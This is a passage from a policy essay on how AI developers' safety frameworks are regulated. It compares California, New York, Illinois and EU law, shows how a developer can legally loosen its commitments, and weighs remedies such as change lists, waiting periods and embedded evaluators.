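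The argument about elections is strong against a vendor that wants to approve individual operations, but it is a weaker defence of "all lawful uses" because the elected government includes Congress as well as the President. Congress has not set a specific standard for autonomous weapons, so what counts as lawful depends heavily on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" therefore lets the Pentagon, as the customer, mostly set its own limits on these weapons.

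Vendors should not make the final decision either. OpenAI and Google showed how easily a company can drop its limits, and a company could also impose limits that most voters oppose. Congress is better placed to decide what the military may do with AI, because it would have to debate the rules in public and the Pentagon could not change them alone.

When a vendor refuses to sell for a particular use, the military can buy from somebody else, so the vendor isn't deciding what the military may do. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If only two or three companies could make a model good enough for a task, and all of them refused, their refusals would begin to resemble a veto. That was not the situation in early 2026, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors.

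The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal much riskier. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the court that no company could promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That probably overstates the ruling, which concerned one company and a particular record, and the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limit on purchased data. But the next vendor to negotiate with the Pentagon will know that it could lose more than the contract by asking for a limit.

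## What could make developers' limits harder to change

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but several governments now attach legal consequences to them. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law begin in January 2028. The European Union also has rules for the most capable models. These laws mostly govern how developers change and follow their frameworks, and let developers decide how strict the frameworks are.

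### Four strengths of constraint

Suppose a developer has promised that outside experts will test every new model before release, and now wants to drop the promise. A law can constrain the developer in four ways:

1. It must disclose the change by publishing the new text.
2. It must justify the change by publishing a reason.
3. It must keep to the current text, so it has to arrange the tests until it changes the framework.
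4. It may not weaken the framework, so it has to go on arranging the tests.

A developer with a legal duty to follow the current text of its own limits breaks the law if it skips a promised test, but it can still delete the promise from the text.

| Rule | Disclose | Justify | Keep to the current text | Barred from weakening | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Within 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
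| New York's RAISE Act | Within 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Within 30 days | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | To the EU's AI Office, within five business days | Yes | Yes, for developers that sign the Code | No, but the Act separately requires them to reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
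| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No | None |

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could probably cite competitors' looser rules. Inventing a reason would be riskier, because the law bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

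The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. The total could be larger if a court counted each release or each day as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, copies most of this wording but is a little more demanding. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

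Illinois added an outside check, a yearly independent audit that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 without amending the Senate's text (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

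In Europe, a developer can sign the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Zhu explains that signatories must assess their frameworks at least once a year and, with each update, include a changelog explaining how and why they changed the framework. The fines are for breaching the Act and are much larger than the American ones. For the company that earns $50 billion, 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

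The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the weakest of these rules. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### How to weaken a framework legally

A developer can get out of a promise in an American framework without breaking any of the three state laws. Suppose its framework says it will not release a model that can help make biological weapons until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards.

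1. On 1 March, the testers get past the safeguards of a new model. If the developer released the model now, it would be violating its own framework.
2. On 2 March, the board changes the framework, which now says that the company "may consider" outside testing.
3. On 3 March, the developer releases the model. It publishes the required report, which summarizes its risk assessments and states how far outsiders were involved.
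4. On 1 April, 30 days after the change, it publishes the new framework and explains that competitors have released similar models.
5. From then on, it complies fully with the weaker text.

The developer's legal risk is highest between 3 March and 1 April, when it has released the model but its website still shows the old promise. California can fine a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the Attorney General could argue that this phrase refers to the published version. But the developer can avoid that argument by publishing the new text on 2 March, so shortening the 30-day publication deadline would not stop it from changing the promise just before release.

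The Illinois audit would not close it either. An auditor could check that the developer published the change and its justification on time, and could criticise weak internal controls. But the auditor would compare the developer's conduct with the new text and find that the developer had complied.

California law protects a developer's safety staff if they warn the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the developer has broken no rule. The Attorney General can pass the warning to the Governor or the Legislature. But the law does not allow a fine solely because a release was dangerous.

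### Does any law set a minimum?

New York briefly had a law that would have covered the March release. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release even if it complied with the developer's own framework.

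Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had proposed replacing it with nearly the exact wording of California's law, which California legislators had changed at the request of AI developers. New York's legislators restored some stricter terms in negotiations. The amended Act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

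The strongest American limit lasted about three months on paper, even though no developer could have amended it alone. Putting a rule in a statute therefore doesn't guarantee that it will last, because developers can lobby legislatures as well as rewrite their own documents.

The three state laws still set minimum procedural requirements. A framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities and how it protects its models from theft. A developer cannot delete its thresholds, but it can raise them. It can also state that it uses outside testing occasionally. The state laws leave other legal duties in place, so people harmed by a model might be able to sue for negligence, though only after the harm.

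The EU's AI Act comes closest to a minimum that a developer cannot lower. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and a developer cannot remove that duty by editing its framework. The European Commission can ask a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. In the March example, the Commission could act even if the developer had fully followed its new framework. But the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and the Code lets each developer propose which risks are acceptable. The Commission could not fine these developers under the Act until August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge the Act by.

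The federal government could remove the American state laws altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the New York and California laws could be prime targets of an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. President Trump has also called for federal *pre-emption*, a federal law that overrides state laws, but Congress does not appear to have passed one by 4 December 2026. California's law provides that it yields to federal law and to any federal contract that strictly conflicts with it. A developer and a federal agency could therefore agree on contract terms that override part of the statute.

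For now, the state laws probably have effects outside the states that passed them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. The loophole that the laws share would therefore have national effects too.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. In the March example, the list would include a line such as "Outside testing before release: weakened from required to optional." Without such a list, a developer could justify the change with many pages about competition and not say that it had weakened the commitment.

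The existing duty to justify changes does not seem to have solved the problem. Zhu compared three revisions from before California's law took effect with five from afterwards. On the stricter test, readers could not identify 60% of the changes before the law and 67% after it. Eight revisions are too few to establish the law's effect, but they show no improvement.

A list of changes would take little work to produce, since software can create a marked-up copy in seconds. When Anthropic made a small revision in April 2026, its marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the written summaries left out two of them. But the marked-up copy did not make clear whether two of the changes tightened or loosened the limits, so a developer would still have to label them.

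A developer could hide a loosened limit by burying the change among hundreds of trivial edits, calling it a clarification, or moving a promise into another document that the duty does not cover. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file without giving it a new version number or address, and two of those involved material changes. Anthropic publishes a changelog for a separate compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

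A law could prevent some of this by requiring developers to keep every dated version public. New York's original Act went partway by making developers retain records of each revision while a model was in use and for five years afterward. But even a perfect list would only show that a limit had been loosened. The developer in the example could publish the line about outside testing and still release the model.

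### Delaying or blocking a loosening

With a *waiting period*, a developer could tighten its framework immediately, but any loosening would take effect only after a delay. If the wait were 90 days, the change of 2 March would not apply until 31 May. Critics, customers and legislators would have three months to object, and the developer could not respond to one model's failed test by rewriting the rule overnight. For much the same reason, Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year delay before new tax rules took effect.

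A developer that expected trouble with a model could get around the 90-day waiting period by loosening the rule when training began, since the wait might be over before anyone tested the model. The law could prevent this by applying the old rule to any model already in training. Someone would also have to decide which changes loosen a rule, and many revisions make a promise stricter in one way and looser in another. The simplest solution is to make these mixed revisions wait too. A delay would hurt the developer most when the old rule was a mistake, or when a looser rule would let it fix a safety problem quickly.

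*Outside consent* would go further, because a regulator or another independent body could refuse a change. The body would need staff who understood the models, and it would have to decide quickly enough not to delay harmless changes. It would depend on the developer for most of its information, as the FISA Court depends on the government, so the developer could describe a change's benefits in detail and say little about its risks. The developer might also avoid asking for consent by reinterpreting the existing text.

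From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office and renewing it at least every two years. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety. But legislators could later build on this requirement by barring the office from accepting a statement until it has approved any weakening of the developer's framework.

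A *no-weakening clause* would ban developers from loosening their limits. It would be easy to administer, but unfair to the developers that had promised most. Suppose one developer tests its models every month and a competitor tests once a year. The clause would stop the first developer from switching to tests every two months, even though it would still be testing six times as often as its competitor. Developers that had not yet written a framework would learn to promise only yearly tests. Legislators could avoid this by setting a minimum that applied equally to every developer.

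*Expiring permissions* would let a developer loosen a limit for a set time. For example, the developer could make outside testing optional for a year, after which the old requirement would return unless an outside body renewed the permission. As with a sunset clause, supporters of the looser rule would have to win each renewal. The body would need to be independent, since a developer could easily renew its own permission.

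By the end of the year, customers might depend on a model the developer had released under the looser rule, and they would press for renewal. A law might exempt models released before the expiry date, much as surveillance continued under an existing certification after Section 702 lapsed in 2026. If a developer had let the public download a model, nobody could take back the copies.

### Evaluators inside the company

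None of these remedies would help much if a developer left its written limits unchanged but wrongly decided that a model was below the threshold, or that a short conversation with a consultant counted as outside testing. Outsiders would notice such errors only if they could see the work behind the decisions.

*Embedded evaluators* are outside experts who work within a company and can watch its tests and decisions as they happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged that it would do the same. It is unclear whether evaluators had started work at either company by 4 December, or on what terms. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could end the arrangement.

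Justice Department lawyers found the FBI's filter tool in much this way, and they could report it to a court. An evaluator who could report a problem only to the company's managers would have much less influence.

Evaluators will be more effective if the company cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding, limit them to tests it expects to pass, or require its approval before they publish. They also need a regulator or board that will act on what they report. Salaries and security checks cost money, and an evaluator might leak a trade secret or help someone steal a model. There may also be too few qualified people who have not worked for a developer and do not hope to.

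Illinois's auditors will have some of this independence by law, but they need to audit a developer only once a year. The developer may also restrict their note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, which could make it hard for them to prove a finding later. A state could give embedded evaluators the auditors' legal right to see documents and let them stay all year.

### Vaguer promises and early mistakes

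Developers may respond to enforceable promises by promising less. Suppose one developer promises that its filters will block 95% of dangerous requests, and they block 93%. Another promises "appropriate safeguards", and its filters block 60%. Under a law that only requires developers to follow their own text, the first can be fined but the second probably cannot. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used vague language for important actions, and fines give developers another reason to keep it vague.

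But a fixed rule may also preserve a mistake, as the first DNA guidelines did for a time. AI developers are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, so some of their thresholds will probably be wrong.

The ratings below are judgments, since nobody has tried most of these remedies on AI developers.

| Remedy | Does it encourage vaguer promises? | Does it preserve mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every change | A little | No |
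| A waiting period | Somewhat | Only during the wait |
| Outside consent | Somewhat | Yes, if the outside body is slow or too cautious |
| A no-weakening clause | A lot | A lot |
| Embedded evaluators | A little | No |
| Expiring permissions | Somewhat | Only if a sensible permission lapses |

Listing changes and embedding evaluators are the remedies least undermined by vague wording and least likely to lock in bad rules. A developer that replaced "will" with "may" would have to list the change as a weakening, although it could still write a vague promise in its first version. Evaluators can report that safeguards block only 60% of dangerous requests even if the framework doesn't mention a number. Under either remedy, a developer could still correct a bad rule, but it could also drop a good one.

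Of the remedies that can at least delay the loosening of a rule, a waiting period does the least damage when the old rule is wrong, because the mistake lasts only a few more months. But it does little about vague rules. To address those, legislators would need to set a minimum that does not depend on what developers write, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York repealed. "Unreasonable" is also vague, but a court would decide what it meant, and the meaning could change as people learned more about the danger.
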